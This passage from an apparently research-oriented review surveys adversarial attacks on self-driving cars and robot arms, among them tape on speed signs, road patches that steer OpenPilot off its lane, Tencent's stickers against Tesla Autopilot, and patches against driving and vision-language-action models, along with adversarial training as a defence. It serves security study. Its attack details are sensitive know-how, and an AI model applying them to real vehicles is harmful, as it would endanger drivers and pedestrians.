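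Of the 30 combinations, 28 failed in all three runs. The other two succeeded in all three, both against the stop-sign function of the same car. The overall success rate was 6.67%, whereas the papers that introduced the attacks had reported an average transfer rate of 51.6%. Those earlier rates also poorly predicted which attack would work. RP2, with a reported transfer rate of 18.9%, produced one of the two successes, while FTE, with a reported rate of 89.8%, produced none.

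Three runs per combination leave a lot of uncertainty. An attack that works half the time would still fail all three runs one time in eight. The low speed also favoured the cars. They started about 50 metres from the sign, a distance that takes 22 seconds to cover at 5 mph and 4.5 seconds at 25 mph, so each car had about five times as many frames in which to detect the sign as it would have on an ordinary street. The researchers recorded only the dashboard display, so the tests do not show whether any of the cars would have driven differently.

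### How memory protects real signs and preserves false ones

While investigating the failures, Wang and colleagues found that most of the cars stored signs for much longer than a tracker would. They parked each car, showed it a sign for one to three seconds, and took the sign away. After 20 to 60 seconds, they drove the car past the spot. Three of the four cars behaved as if the sign were still there. When the sign was a speed limit, the new limit appeared on the dashboard as the car passed the empty spot.

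The researchers call this spatial memorization. The car stores a detected sign and its location until it has driven past that location, however long that takes. By contrast, the trackers in the stop-sign simulations dropped an object after at most 40 missed frames.

Memory makes hiding a sign harder, because one successful detection anywhere on the approach is enough for the car to store it. It makes creating a false sign easier for the same reason. Suppose that the car can detect the sign from distance d, travels at speed v and needs time t to store a sign. The approach then contains

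m = d / (v · t)

separate opportunities to store it. If the attack succeeds at opportunity j with probability f_j, the chances of overall success are

hiding: f₁ × f₂ × … × f_m

appearing: 1 − (1 − f₁)(1 − f₂) … (1 − f_m).

At 25 mph, with a detection distance of 30 metres and half a second to store a sign, m is about 5. An attack that works half the time at each opportunity would therefore hide a real sign on 3% of approaches but make a false one appear on 97%.

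Wang and colleagues applied the formulas to detection rates they measured with printed signs and public detectors. With full access to the detector, RP2 succeeded in 56.8% of frames on average but would hide a sign from a car with memory only 6.6% of the time. The corresponding rates were 47.5% and 5.2% for FTE, and 87.1% and 45.1% for SIB. An appearing attack from the same paper as SIB would succeed 87.6% of the time with full access and 64.2% after transfer to other detectors.

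The formulas assume that the opportunities are independent. If successes tend to follow one another, hiding is easier than the formulas predict. The figures for appearing attacks are also calculated, because the researchers did not try to make the four cars detect false signs.

Sign memory cannot explain all 28 failures either. One of the four cars did not store signs, and no attack hid a sign from it, so some of the patterns must have failed to transfer. The car with the vulnerable stop-sign function did store signs, so the two successful patterns must have kept it from registering the sign during the whole approach. The overall rate therefore understates how serious those two results are.

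*Spoofing Mobileye 630's Video Camera* (2021) describes experiments in which a traffic sign projected from a drone made a Mobileye 630 PRO, a commercial driver-warning device, issue a false notification. A person might also mistake the projected sign for a real one, so this is a borderline adversarial example.

### Misread speed limits

An attacker may also want the car to misread the number on a sign. Morgulis, Kreines and colleagues (2019), in *Fooling a Real Car with Adversarial Traffic Signs*, tried this on a production car whose sign reader they could not inspect. They used their own classifiers to generate about 1,500 altered speed signs, with grey perturbations that could pass for wear or sun damage. To avoid printing them all, they displayed the signs on a television, photographed the screen from various distances and angles, and gave the photographs to a different classifier.

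About 100 signs misled that classifier from more than 90% of the positions. The researchers picked a smaller set by hand, printed the signs at full size and placed them around a test track in the Negev desert, mixed with ordinary signs. They drove several laps at 30 to 70 km/h and recorded what the car's sign reader reported.

Around 40% of the altered signs fooled the car's sign reader, and those signs worked on almost every lap. Some unexpectedly froze the sign reader for about a minute, which Morgulis and colleagues counted as a success. They counted it as a failure if the car ignored the sign, although an attacker trying to hide the speed limit would want that result.

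The 40% figure applies only to signs that passed the selection, and most of the 1,500 did not. This matters less than it would in a test of a defence, because a real attacker can select signs in the same way. The experiment recorded the reading but not the car's speed, so it did not test the fifth premise.

A car's memory for signs may protect it against misreading, depending on which reading it keeps. Wang and colleagues point out that if a later reading replaces an earlier one, the attack on a speed sign has to work only on the last stretch before the car passes it. If the car keeps its first reading, the attack has to work only on the stretch farthest from the sign.

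The security company McAfee traced an error from a road sign to a car's speed in tests on two 2016 Teslas with a Mobileye camera, described in *Model Hacking ADAS to Pave Safer Roads for Autonomous Vehicles* (2020). The researchers began with four stickers designed to fool their own classifier, and the Mobileye camera misread the sign almost immediately. They removed stickers one by one until only a strip of black tape about two inches long remained. The strip extended the middle bar of the "3" on a 35 mph sign, and the car read the sign as 85.

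On these cars, the driver could double-tap a lever to set the cruise control to the limit on the last sign. When the driver did so after passing the altered sign, the car began to accelerate towards 85 mph. The driver braked well before it reached that speed.

The final attack took only a strip of tape and some trial and error, with no gradients or knowledge of the camera's network. It worked because the car acted on the camera's reading with almost no checks. The car did not compare the misread limit with a second sensor or with its position on a map, and the cruise control accepted a limit 50 mph above the one on the sign. The remaining safeguard was the driver, who in this test expected the error.

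### Lane keeping

A lane-centring system finds the lane lines in each camera frame, plots a path midway between them and steers along it. In *Dirty Road Can Attack*, Sato, Shen and colleagues (2020) attacked OpenPilot's system with a road patch that looks like a dirty repair. The pattern uses only shades of grey darker than the lane lines, and the patch reproduces any lane line it covers, so a driver still sees the correct lane.

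One misleading frame has almost no effect on such a system. OpenPilot limits how fast the steering angle can change, and on some vehicles the limit is 0.25 degrees every hundredth of a second. The angle can therefore change by at most 1.25 degrees before the next frame arrives, which moves a car at 45 mph sideways by 0.3 millimetres. The patch therefore has to mislead the network in many consecutive frames, and every wrong steering command changes the camera's view of the patch.

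Sato and colleagues included the car's motion in their attack. They used a simple vehicle model to predict where each steering error would take the car, computed how the patch would look from there, and optimised the patch's pattern over the whole predicted sequence. The steering calculation has no usable gradient, so their loss function rewards detected lane lines that bend to one side.

They tested the attack on 80 scenarios from recorded drives, inserting the patch into the images digitally. An attack succeeded if it pushed the car out of its lane within 2.5 seconds, a commonly used average for drivers' reaction time to a road hazard. This required a sideways movement of 0.735 metres on a motorway or 0.285 metres on a local road. Depending on how visible they allowed the pattern to be, 97.5% to 100% of attacks succeeded, in about 0.9 seconds on average. A driver who reacted in 1.5 seconds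 would usually be too late to prevent this.

In a survey of 100 people, when shown the patch at the visibility that Sato and colleagues chose for their other tests, fewer than 15% said they would take control 2.5 seconds before the car left its lane. A clean repair patch worried people about as much as the adversarial one.

A comparison with simpler attacks shows how much the motion model contributed.

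| Length of the patch | Attack that predicts the car's motion | Attack optimised over varied views of one frame | Painted false lane line |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 m | 66.25% | 0% | 2.5% |
| 18 m | 82.5% | 8.75% | 13.75% |
| 24 m | 90.75% | 21.25% | 31.25% |
| 36 m | 100% | 50% | 53.75% |

The second attack uses expectation over transformation, which picks changes of view at random. In a closed loop, however, the view changes because of how the attack affects the steering.

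### From a simulated patch to a real car

Sato and colleagues tested the steps of their attack separately, and no single experiment went from a printed patch on a road to a moving car. To check that the pattern still worked when printed and viewed through a real camera, they built a paper road at one-twelfth scale and pointed OpenPilot's own camera device at it. The system output a steering angle of 24.5 degrees to the left, close to the 23.4 degrees predicted from the digital version. Without the patch, the angle was 0.9 degrees to the right. The effect persisted under 12 lighting conditions, from roughly sunset to an overcast midday.

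In a driving simulator, the car hit a concrete barrier or an oncoming truck in all ten runs from each of 18 starting positions. The simulated patch was 5.4 metres wide and 70 metres long, so laying it would be far more conspicuous than putting a sticker on a sign. Sato and colleagues estimated that a version in eight pieces, each taking two people 5 to 10 seconds to lay, would succeed 93.8% of the time.

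The last test used a 2019 Toyota Camry at about 28 mph on a dead-end road, with cardboard boxes just outside the lane. The researchers fed the false lane positions from the simulation directly into OpenPilot's software instead of laying a patch. The car hit the boxes in all ten runs with the attack and in none of the ten without it.

The Camry's other safety features were switched on. The lane-departure warning did not sound, because it used the same false lane positions as the steering. The forward-collision warning sounded in five of the ten runs, on average 0.46 seconds before impact. Automatic emergency braking never activated. Sato and colleagues suggest that Toyota had set it to brake only when a collision was almost certain, to avoid sudden stops in normal traffic.

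The test is good evidence for the fourth and fifth premises on this car, because a lane error of the predicted size passed through the control software and caused a collision. But it assumes the third premise. If a real full-scale patch misled the network less consistently than the simulated one, the car would drift less.

Sato and colleagues tested only OpenPilot, and the attacker had full access to its network. When they took patterns made for one of three versions of OpenPilot's lane model and tried them on the other versions, 63% of the attacks still worked on average. They could not test Tesla's or General Motors' software because it is not public.

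### Stickers that led a Tesla out of its lane

Researchers at the Chinese company Tencent had already misled a Tesla's lane keeping with objects on a real surface. Tencent Keen Security Lab's *Experimental Security Research of Tesla Autopilot* (2019) reports tests on a Model S with software from 2018. The researchers first tried to make the car lose a real lane line. They succeeded only with patches around the line that they thought a driver would notice, and they concluded that the lane recognition was robust. They suspected that Tesla had trained the network on many broken and partly hidden lines.

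A network that can recognise a lane from a few worn markings may also detect a lane where none exists. Tencent Keen Security Lab placed a few small stickers on the ground at an intersection, in a line slanting towards the opposite side of the road. The car treated them as a continuation of its lane and steered into the lane for oncoming traffic. The lab attributed this to the car relying only on camera-based lane recognition and not checking whether the lane led the wrong way.

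The location of the stickers matters because an intersection has no real lane lines to conflict with them. In the comparison by Sato and colleagues, a 12-metre painted false line succeeded only 2.5% of the time on roads where the real lines were visible.

The laboratory's other experiment targeted the automatic wipers, which a neural network switches on when it detects rain. A pattern on a television in front of the car started the wipers on a dry windscreen. Here too, the network's output passed through only a simple threshold before reaching a motor. The fourth premise held easily, but the fifth did not, because running the wipers on a dry windscreen endangers nobody.

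### Why lanes proved more vulnerable than signs

*Experimental Evaluation of Security Attacks on Self-Driving Car Platforms* (2026) cites the lane and stop-sign results together to argue for closed-loop tests on physical hardware. Lane keeping is easier to attack because it needs a correct estimate all the time. Each wrong estimate turns the wheels a little further, and the car has no stored detection to rely on. A stop sign requires only one decision, which the car can make after a short run of correct detections at any time before the braking point.

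A road patch also takes up much more of the image than a sign does. When the car has to start braking for a sign, the sign is still small and far away, whereas a patch lies directly ahead, in the part of the frame that the lane network uses. On a local road, an error that shifts the car by less than 30 centimetres is enough to put it over the line.

But Sato and colleagues also built the car's motion into their attack from the start, while the stop-sign attacks that failed in 2023 were computed without accounting for braking or tracking. The 12-metre patch never succeeded when Sato and colleagues left the motion out, and most of the simulated cars ran the stop sign once Wang and colleagues took braking into account. Much of the apparent difference between lanes and signs therefore comes from how well the attacker modelled the rest of the system.

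### Manufacturers' responses and evidence of real attacks

In a reply that Tencent Keen Security Lab published with its findings on the sticker experiment, Tesla said the attack was "not a real-world concern", because a driver can override Autopilot at any time and should always be ready to. However, the driver may react too late. An attentive driver at an intersection has a fair chance of noticing that the car is heading for the wrong side of the road, but Sato and colleagues designed their lane patch to work faster than drivers react.

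McAfee told Tesla and Mobileye about the altered speed sign in the autumn of 2019. According to McAfee, both were grateful for the research but had no plans to fix the cameras already on the road. Mobileye said that newer versions handled such cases, and a 2020 car with the latest camera did not misread the sign in McAfee's very limited tests. The newest Teslas no longer used Mobileye cameras and did not appear to read speed signs. In *Hackers trick Tesla into breaking speed limit by 50mph*, a Mobileye spokesperson said that autonomous vehicles would use other sources, such as crowdsourced maps, as well as cameras. A map that records a limit of 35 mph would show that a reading of 85 was wrong, but it would not help with a temporary sign missing from the map.

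Wang and colleagues informed the manufacturers of all four cars they tested, including the one with the vulnerable stop-sign function. They do not report what any of the companies changed.

Fortune (2020) reported that McAfee did not consider the tape a serious risk to motorists. McAfee called its work "highly academic at this time", although it thought someone could use such an attack to cause harm.

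The most direct statement on whether anyone has done so comes from Tesla, which told Tencent Keen Security Lab in 2019 that it had "never seen a single customer ever affected" by any of the research in the laboratory's report. Tesla was responding to a separate attack, in which the laboratory broke into the car's computer and steered the car with a gamepad, but the wording also covers the road stickers. It does not cover other manufacturers, other kinds of attack or the years since. A company can also count only the cases that somebody recognises. A strip of tape on a speed sign looks like vandalism, and a driver whose car speeds up or drifts would have little reason to report it as an attack.

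## Tests on networks that choose the action

In the stop-sign and lane tests, the attacked network described the road, and other software decided how to drive. Some networks output the path or the action itself, so an error is itself a wrong path or action. Most of these systems still have some hand-written software between the network and the motors, so the fourth premise does not hold automatically.

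### Learned game players

Researchers first attacked networks of this kind in video games. A policy is a network that takes an observation, such as the last few frames of a game, and outputs an action. Reinforcement learning trains the policy by trial and error to maximize reward, which in a game means a high score. Because no one labels the correct action for each frame, Huang, Papernot and colleagues (2017), in *Adversarial Attacks on Neural Network Policies*, treated the policy's own preferred action as correct and used the fast gradient sign method to make the policy less likely to choose it.

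"Adversarial Attacks on Neural Network Policies" (2017) tested attacks on policies for four Atari games, trained with three different algorithms. Each observation consisted of four grey frames of 84 by 84 pixels, or 28,224 values between 0 and 1. In many cases, changing every value by 0.001 cut the score by half or more. A change of 0.001 is about a quarter of one brightness level in an ordinary 8-bit image, so it disappears when a program stores the frame in that format. An attacker would have to alter the numbers inside the software, because an ordinary camera could not register such a small change.

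Another version of the attack concentrated the same total change on a few pixels, enough to turn about 28 values from black to white or the reverse. In Pong, the best perturbation of this type drew a fake ball below the real one, and the policy missed the real ball. Huang and colleagues found that this version did the most damage. In most cases, it was nearly as effective when the perturbations were computed on a policy trained with a different algorithm.

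An attacker does not need to alter every frame. In Pong, the paddle's movements matter little while the ball is far away. In 2017, Lin and colleagues proposed attacking only when the policy strongly prefers one action over the others. *Delving into adversarial attacks on deep policies* (2017) used the agent's value function, its estimate of the reward still to come, to choose when to attack. Timing the attack this way was more efficient than altering every frame.

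### An adversary who changes only the observation

Zhang, Chen and colleagues gave this problem a formal definition in 2020, the state-adversarial Markov decision process. At each step, the world is in a state s. The adversary replaces it with a false observation ν(s) from a permitted set B(s), such as all images within a perturbation budget. The policy π chooses an action a based on the false observation, but the world responds from the true state:

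a ~ π(· | ν(s)), next state ~ p(· | s, a)

The reward also depends on the true state. Similarly, the false lane position in the control-loop equations affects the car's motion only through the controller's response.

If the policy is fixed, the attacker faces an ordinary reinforcement-learning problem, in which the policy is part of the environment and the agent's losses are the attacker's reward. The strongest attack may therefore cause a harmless error now to bring the agent to a state where a later error does more damage. An attack that treats each frame separately does not take these later effects into account.

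The main result is an upper bound on the expected loss of reward. The bound is κ, the largest change in the policy's action probabilities that any permitted observation can cause, times a constant that grows with the size of the rewards and with how far into the future they count. The loss is limited because an attack that changes the action with a probability of at most κ at each step leaves all N actions unchanged with a probability of at least (1 − κ)ᴺ. For κ = 0.001 and 1,000 steps, that is 37%.

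The bound is of little use for a policy that always takes its top-scoring action, because κ is 1 if any permitted perturbation changes that action in any state. The model also assumes that the adversary can choose a new false observation at every step, which fits an attack on the camera feed better than a patch glued to the road.

### Patches that stop a car but cannot steer it

Wong and colleagues tested fixed patches on three driving programs from the CARLA competition, TCP, NEAT and Rails. All three use cameras but not lidar. The attacker knew the weights of each network but nothing about the software around it, and the researchers left the driving code unmodified. Every test was closed-loop, and the patches were part of the simulated scene, so the attacker didn't need access to the camera stream.

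To stop a car whose network outputs waypoints, the patch pulls the waypoints towards the car, which lowers the planned speed. For a network that outputs commands, the patch raises the braking value. Such patches stopped all three cars on a straight road. With TCP, the attack worked in each of three runs. A patch of random noise did not stop the car, nor did one that the researchers computed without allowing for changes in colour and lighting. They switched off the simulator's lighting effects on the patch, so these tests don't show how well it would work in real sun and shadow.

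Steering attacks were much less successful. The researchers tried to send TCP and NEAT into the opposite lane on a straight road, and to make them miss a right turn. The patches redirected the waypoints but hardly changed the steering commands, and neither car left its lane. Both programs steer towards the next GPS target when the waypoints stray too far from it. This rule replaces the steering angle but not the speed, which probably explains why the stopping attacks worked.

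Wong and colleagues then separated the effects of the network, the rules and the controller:

- They replaced the network's direction with a constant false one. With the rules on, the cars stayed in their lanes. With the rules off, they left them.
- They restored the network and used the patch with the rules off. TCP now left its lane, but NEAT still followed the turn.

They suggest that NEAT's PID controller stopped the attack. But a constant false direction passed through the same controller, so the controller does not block every error. The patch only weakened NEAT's right turn, and this smaller error may not have been enough to push the car out of its lane.

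Wong and colleagues also analysed the routes through the test town and found that the GPS rule alone makes steering attacks on TCP impossible in at least 30% of locations. That figure comes from the geometry of the routes, not from attack trials. But earlier research had found that such rules can cause driving errors when nobody is attacking.

### A screen on the car ahead

A fixed patch cannot respond when the car resists it. Sun, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Crash*, put the patch on a screen at the back of another vehicle, which drives about 12 metres ahead of the target. The aim is to lead the car to a different destination without a crash. The attacker prepares five patches in advance, for steering 18 or 6 degrees to either side or going straight. A rear camera then tracks the target, and software computes the correction

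Δφ = −k₁ · l − k₂ · Δθ

where l is the target's sideways distance from the attacker's route, Δθ is the error in its heading, and k₁ and k₂ are constants. The screen shows the patch closest to this correction. In effect, the attacker runs a control loop of their own, with the other car as the machine under control.

The closed-loop tests in CARLA used TCP and SimLingo, a driving model that combines vision and language. The attacker knew the weights of the target's network but had no access to its camera stream, live outputs or planned route. For each model, 34 of 39 attempted diversions succeeded, meaning the car arrived within a few metres of the attacker's destination. On routes with three junctions, the rate fell to 10 of 13. The car steered as the attacker intended after only about three-quarters of patch changes, so feedback must have corrected many of the failures.

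On one route, the attack failed in 3 of the 14 weather conditions tested, because of heavy rain and a low sun reflecting off the lead vehicle. Patches computed on one version of TCP also worked on two others, but these versions are closely related, so the test provides little evidence about whether the patches would work on an unrelated network.

TCP's GPS rule should have made this attack difficult. Sun and colleagues ran TCP with its default settings but don't discuss whether the rule was active, so their result doesn't directly contradict that of Wong and colleagues. The results for the 39 routes also lack a comparison with a blank screen, which would show how often the car simply followed the vehicle in front.

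A physical test used two small hobby cars indoors and a phone to display the patches. TCP steered the rear car, which had instructions to go straight. In one room, the left patch turned its wheels an average of 20.5 degrees to the left, and the right patch turned them an average of 13.1 degrees to the right. Without a patch, the average was 1.4 degrees. The patches can therefore change a car's steering through a real camera, but the cars did not drive a whole diverted route.

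### Attacks inside the camera feed

Other closed-loop tests alter the camera images directly. In *AD²*, Sahu, Hazra and colleagues (2026) tested Transfuser and Interfuser, two driving programs that combine cameras with lidar, by altering only the camera images. Two of their attacks imitate physical interference: blur from sound waves that disturb the image stabiliser, and coloured stripes from electromagnetic signals. The third adds faint perturbations that make object detectors report objects that are not there. It requires access to the camera stream, but the attacker computes the perturbations on other models and never queries the target.

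The driving score is the percentage of the route completed, multiplied by a penalty factor for each violation. The factor is 0.5 for hitting a pedestrian and 0.6 for hitting another vehicle, so a car that completes the route but hits two vehicles scores 36.

| Change to the camera images | Transfuser's score | Interfuser's score |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100 | 74.2 |
| Blur in every frame | 0.1 | 1.5 |
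| Blur in every 4th frame | 18.0 | 26.1 |
| Blur in every 11th frame | 36.0 | 70.0 |
| False objects (4 brightness levels) in every frame | 23.4 | 70.0 |
| False objects in every 4th frame | 1.1 | 70.0 |
| False objects in every 11th frame | 60.0 | 42.0 |
| Severe stripes in every frame | 0.3 | 60.0 |
| Severe stripes in every 4th frame | 100 | 12.6 |
| Severe stripes in every 11th frame | 21.6 | 100 |

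Altering fewer than two frames a second sometimes caused a collision or another violation, even with intact lidar data. But all the scores come from one route of 1,130 metres, and chance events in traffic must explain part of the pattern. Severe stripes in every fourth frame did not lower Transfuser's score, while the same stripes in every eleventh frame lowered it by more than half. Interfuser sometimes scored higher under attack than without one, because it drove so cautiously in the normal run that it ran out of time.

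Sahu and colleagues credit Interfuser's smaller losses to its safety controller, which limits the car's actions. This is plausible, but the two programs also use different networks. The controller did not prevent a low score when every frame was blurred. Blurring removes information from the images, so that score is not evidence that an adversarial example misled the network.

Zeng, He and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Flow Matching for Imperceptible Attacks on End-to-End Autonomous Driving*, tried to make the changes imperceptible. Their attack encodes the image with a generative model, shifts the encoding to change the driving network's internal features as much as possible, and decodes the result, rather than adding noise to the pixels. The attacker needs gradients from part of the target network and access to the camera stream.

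In closed-loop tests with SimLingo on ten routes, the new attack altered every tenth frame and reduced the average share of the route completed from 100% to 17.3%. Projected gradient descent, which left much more visible noise, reduced it to 23.1%. A method that changes colours reduced it to zero, but only because the car never moved. The new attack more often drove the car off the road, which is more dangerous than stalling it.

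Zeng and colleagues used formulas to judge whether the changes were imperceptible and did not test this with people. The altered images had an average SSIM of 0.956 and an LPIPS distance of 0.075. Speed is a bigger obstacle, because each altered frame took about 6.7 seconds to compute. A simulator can be paused for that long, but a car at 50 km/h travels 93 metres in that time. They suggest preparing patterns in advance and printing them, but they did not test this.

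In open-loop transfer tests, perturbations made for SimLingo caused a safety violation in Transfuser's predicted path in 12.8% of cases, while those made for Transfuser caused one in SimLingo's predicted path in 46.7%.

### What small robots add

*Experimental Evaluation of Security Attacks on Self-Driving Car Platforms* reports tests of attacks on real hardware, using two small wheeled robots. Each attack was run ten times, with five seconds of normal driving and eight seconds under attack. The main results come from one of the robots, on which a network predicted a target point on the track and a simple controller steered towards it. The attacker had already broken into the software and could alter images before they reached the network.

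The average steering deviation, in the units of the steering command, rose from 0.018 in normal driving to 0.272 under the fast gradient sign method and 0.419 under projected gradient descent. The perturbation budget was large, at about 57 brightness levels out of 255.

The result for projected gradient descent is also hard to interpret. The search started from a random point within the budget and took ten steps, each one-hundredth of the budget, so it could move each value by at most a tenth of the budget. Most of the perturbation was therefore random noise. The computation also cut the frame rate by 68.5%, but this probably contributed little to the deviation, because dropping frames without altering any images cut the frame rate by 74.8% and produced a deviation of only 0.083.

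An attacker with this much access may not need an adversarial example. Overwriting the steering command after the network had computed it took almost no computing power and caused an average deviation of 0.723, although the results varied widely between runs. Perturbing the camera feed makes sense mainly if the attacker can reach the images but not the commands, or wants the failure to look like the network's error.

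Only one attack in the study altered the physical scene, using a projector to cast false lane lines on the floor. It caused a steering deviation of 0.274 without access to the software. But like the traffic sign projected from a drone, it is a borderline case of an adversarial example. The study measured steering deviation and did not record whether the robots left the track or hit anything.

### Robot arms that follow instructions

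A vision-language-action model takes camera images and a written instruction, such as "put the bottle into the pot", and outputs a robot's movements. Researchers usually test these models in a closed loop on LIBERO, a set of simulated household tasks for a robot arm.

*Exploring the Adversarial Vulnerabilities of Vision-Language-Action Models in Robotics* (2024) computed patches on one version of OpenVLA, an open model, and tested them on versions trained for other groups of tasks. *Hidden in Plain Sight* (2026) later found that OpenVLA failed at every task when an attacker who had its weights placed an optimised patch in view. It failed at 23.5% of tasks with no patch and 39.5% with an ordinary patch, so an unfamiliar object alone explains a small part of the increase in failures.

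*Model-agnostic Adversarial Attack and Defense for Vision-Language-Action Models* (2025) found that two newer models, OpenVLA-OFT and π0, resisted its patches better than OpenVLA did. The optimised patches tended to look like robot arms. The paper suggests that OpenVLA's vision component was fitted too closely to the arm's appearance in its training images, most of which came from a camera facing the robot. The newer models can also use a camera on the robot's wrist.

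But a better patch reduced that advantage within about a year. Liu, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *One Patch, Many Policies*, computed a single 25-centimetre square pattern to lie under an object that the robot has to pick up. The search does not aim for any particular wrong movement, because the right movement differs from task to task. It makes the network's last internal representation, just before the action, as different as possible from what it would be without the patch. One version measures the difference as

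D = 1 − cos(h, h′)

where h and h′ are the lists of internal values without and with the patch. D is 0 if the two lists point in the same direction and grows as they diverge.

They computed the patch on one model, FastWAM, and tested it unchanged on four others. FastWAM, LaWAM and Cosmos Policy are world action models, a related type that also learns to predict how the scene will change. Each figure is the share of 400 simulated attempts in which the robot completed its task.

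| Model | No patch | Random pattern | Optimised patch |
|---|---|---|---|
| FastWAM | 95.5% | 62.3% | 32.5% |
| LaWAM | 99.0% | 92.3% | 36.8% |
| Cosmos Policy | 98.5% | 86.0% | 38.8% |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 96.3% | 87.5% | 50.0% |
| π0 | 93.0% | 76.3% | 26.0% |

On LaWAM, the random pattern caused only a tenth of the loss that the optimised patch did, but on FastWAM it caused about half. Comparing the optimised patch only with an empty table would therefore overstate how much the optimisation adds.

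The patch's location mattered as much as its pattern. When Liu and colleagues moved the same patch to fixed places on the table, away from the objects, the robots still completed between 50.5% and 91% of tasks. An attacker can also choose which part of a task fails by choosing where to put the patch. In six tasks with two objects to move, a patch under the second object reduced success to 2.3%, but in 90% of the failures the robot had already handled the first object correctly.

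These attacks require the weights of some model, though not necessarily the target's. *Exploiting Vulnerabilities* (2026) describes an attack that uses only the target model's outputs. The attack searches for a pattern to put on a sphere that the attacker places in the robot's workspace.

### Trials on real robot arms

*Partially Observable Adversarial Patch Attacks on Vision-Language-Action Models in Robotics* (2026) reports the clearest results on a physical robot, from two tasks that were each run 50 times with a patch and 50 times without. Success at putting a bottle into a pot fell from 72% to 12%, and success at moving a toy tiger from one bowl to another fell from 58% to 8%. These differences are far too large to be chance, but the robot was unreliable even without an attack. The published comparison doesn't include an ordinary patch, so part of the drop may not be due to the adversarial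 pattern, since a random pattern greatly disturbed some of the simulated robots. The attacker had partial access to the model and to the start of each run.

*Hidden in Plain Sight* showed a more controlled effect on a real robot arm that was placing a slice of bread in a basket. When someone put the printed patch into the camera's view, the arm moved to a position the attacker had chosen and stayed there. It resumed the task when the person removed the patch, and froze again when the patch was put back. Liu and colleagues also report that printed versions of their patches disrupted a real robot.

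These studies count a frozen arm, a dropped object and a violent swing alike as task failures, so their failure rates don't measure how often the robot did something dangerous. The rates are strong evidence for the fourth premise, because the wrong output reaches the motors, but they provide little evidence about the fifth.

### Whether removing hand-written modules raises exposure

Wong and colleagues tested TCP with and without its rules, using the same network, patch and road, and only the car without rules left its lane. This is the best evidence that the rules protect the car from the patch. The comparison between Transfuser and Interfuser also supports this, but it is weaker evidence because the programs differ in more than the safety controller.

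A hand-written module can stop an attack if it compares the network's output with independent information, but it adds almost no protection if it simply carries out that output. TCP's GPS rule blocked false steering but not a false stop. On the Tesla with the Mobileye camera, hand-written software accepted a speed limit of 85 mph without checking it. OpenPilot's steering limits slowed the lane attack but did not prevent it.

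The rules may also give less protection against an attacker who knows them. Wong and colleagues did not account for the GPS rule when they computed their patches. If a rule rejects any direction more than 30 degrees from the GPS target, the attacker can aim for 25 degrees. The direction to the target changes as the car drifts, so the rule may still reject the attacker's direction, and only a closed-loop test could show whether the attack works.

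Such a test would need to compare one network with and without its rules, using a new attack computed for each version. It would also need a full-size car, because the tests of driving networks used simulators or small indoor vehicles. None of them included a commercial end-to-end system such as Tesla's, or the layer that checks trajectories in Waymo's cars. TCP has about 27 million parameters, and SimLingo is built on a model with about a billion. Their failures show that end-to-end driving can be vulnerable, but they don't establish how often a patch would mislead the much more heavily tested systems on public roads.

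## Training networks to resist perturbations and proving that they do

Rules, trackers and drivers would matter less if the network itself gave the right output on altered images. Researchers have tried to achieve this by training networks on attacks and by proving that no perturbation within a stated size limit can change the output.

### One step of adversarial training

Adversarial training looks for weights θ that keep the average loss small even after an attacker has picked the worst perturbation for each image. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, write this as

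min over θ of E over (x, y) of [ max over ‖δ‖∞ ≤ 8/255 of L(f(x + δ), y) ]

where f is the network with weights θ, L is the cross-entropy loss and E is the average over the data. The inner maximum is the attacker's problem and the outer minimum is the trainer's. Nobody can solve the inner problem exactly, so each training step approximates it:

1. Take a batch of training images with their correct labels.
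2. Hold the weights fixed and run projected gradient descent on each image, commonly ten steps of 2/255, to find a perturbation that makes the loss large.
3. Hold the perturbations fixed, compute the gradient of the loss on the altered images with respect to the weights, and move the weights a small step to lower the loss.

The next batch needs new perturbations, because the new weights have different weak points. Bartoldson and colleagues put the cost at nine times that of an ordinary training step. (Ten attack steps don't make it eleven times, partly because an attack needs no gradients for the weights.)

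TRADES, a common variant, uses the ordinary loss on the unaltered image plus a penalty for any difference between the network's outputs on x and x + δ. The weight of the penalty sets the balance between robustness and ordinary accuracy.

All of this depends on the strength of the attack in the second step. If the attack is weak, training can reduce the loss by making adversarial examples harder to find without making the network robust. *Auto-ART* (2026), which surveys tests of defences, notes that even TRADES can cause this effect, known as gradient masking, under some settings.

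### The cost in accuracy

Suppose a classifier can use either one visible feature, which indicates the right class 90% of the time, or 100 faint ones. Each faint feature leans towards the right class by 0.02 on average, with a standard deviation of 0.1. Averaging all 100 reduces the standard deviation to 0.01, so the average indicates the right class 97.7% of the time. An attacker who can shift each faint feature by 0.04 changes the average lean from +0.02 to −0.02, and accuracy falls to 2.3%. If the attacker cannot change the visible feature, adversarial training makes the classifier rely on it instead. Accuracy is then 90% with or without an attack, which is 7.7 percentage points lower than the faint features give when there is no attack.

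In *VanillaBench*, Bunzel (2026) measured this loss of accuracy for all 186 adversarially trained models on the RobustBench leaderboard. On unaltered CIFAR-10 images, they were on average 7.6 percentage points less accurate than ordinary networks of the same or a similar architecture. On ImageNet, the average gap was 8.5 points. An ImageNet classifier that is right 83% of the time would drop to about 74.5%, making about 50% more mistakes even when nobody is attacking it. A vehicle would risk these extra mistakes on every trip, in exchange for protection against an attack that may never come.

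The accuracy gap between robust and ordinary models has narrowed. New robust ImageNet models averaged 62.6% accuracy on unaltered images in 2019, 25 points below the best ordinary model of the time, and 77.4% in 2024, less than 14 points below. *Revisiting the Adversarial Robustness-Accuracy Tradeoff in Robot Learning* (2022) found that larger networks lost less accuracy and suggested that still larger ones might close the gap entirely, though so far they haven't.

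Redgrave and Czajka attribute the lost accuracy to fragile but predictive details that adversarial training wipes out. They therefore leave unperturbed the regions of each training image that a person or another network has marked as important, so that the network can still learn fragile details there. They report better accuracy on unaltered images without much loss of robustness, with the largest gains against small perturbations. MixedNUTS instead combines a robust network with an ordinary one. RobustBench lists it at 95.19% on unaltered CIFAR-10 images and 69.71% under attack, so a defender can regain some accuracy by giving up a few points of robustness.

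### How robust the best networks are

The table gives the leading results on the two standard benchmarks. The perturbation budget for ImageNet is half that for CIFAR-10, so the two robust accuracies aren't directly comparable.

| Images and budget | Classifier | Accuracy on unaltered images | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Ordinary training | 94.78% | 0% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Mądry and colleagues' method (2017) | 87.14% | 44.04% |
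| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | Bartoldson and colleagues (2024) | 93.68% | 73.71% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | People (rough estimate) | – | About 90% |
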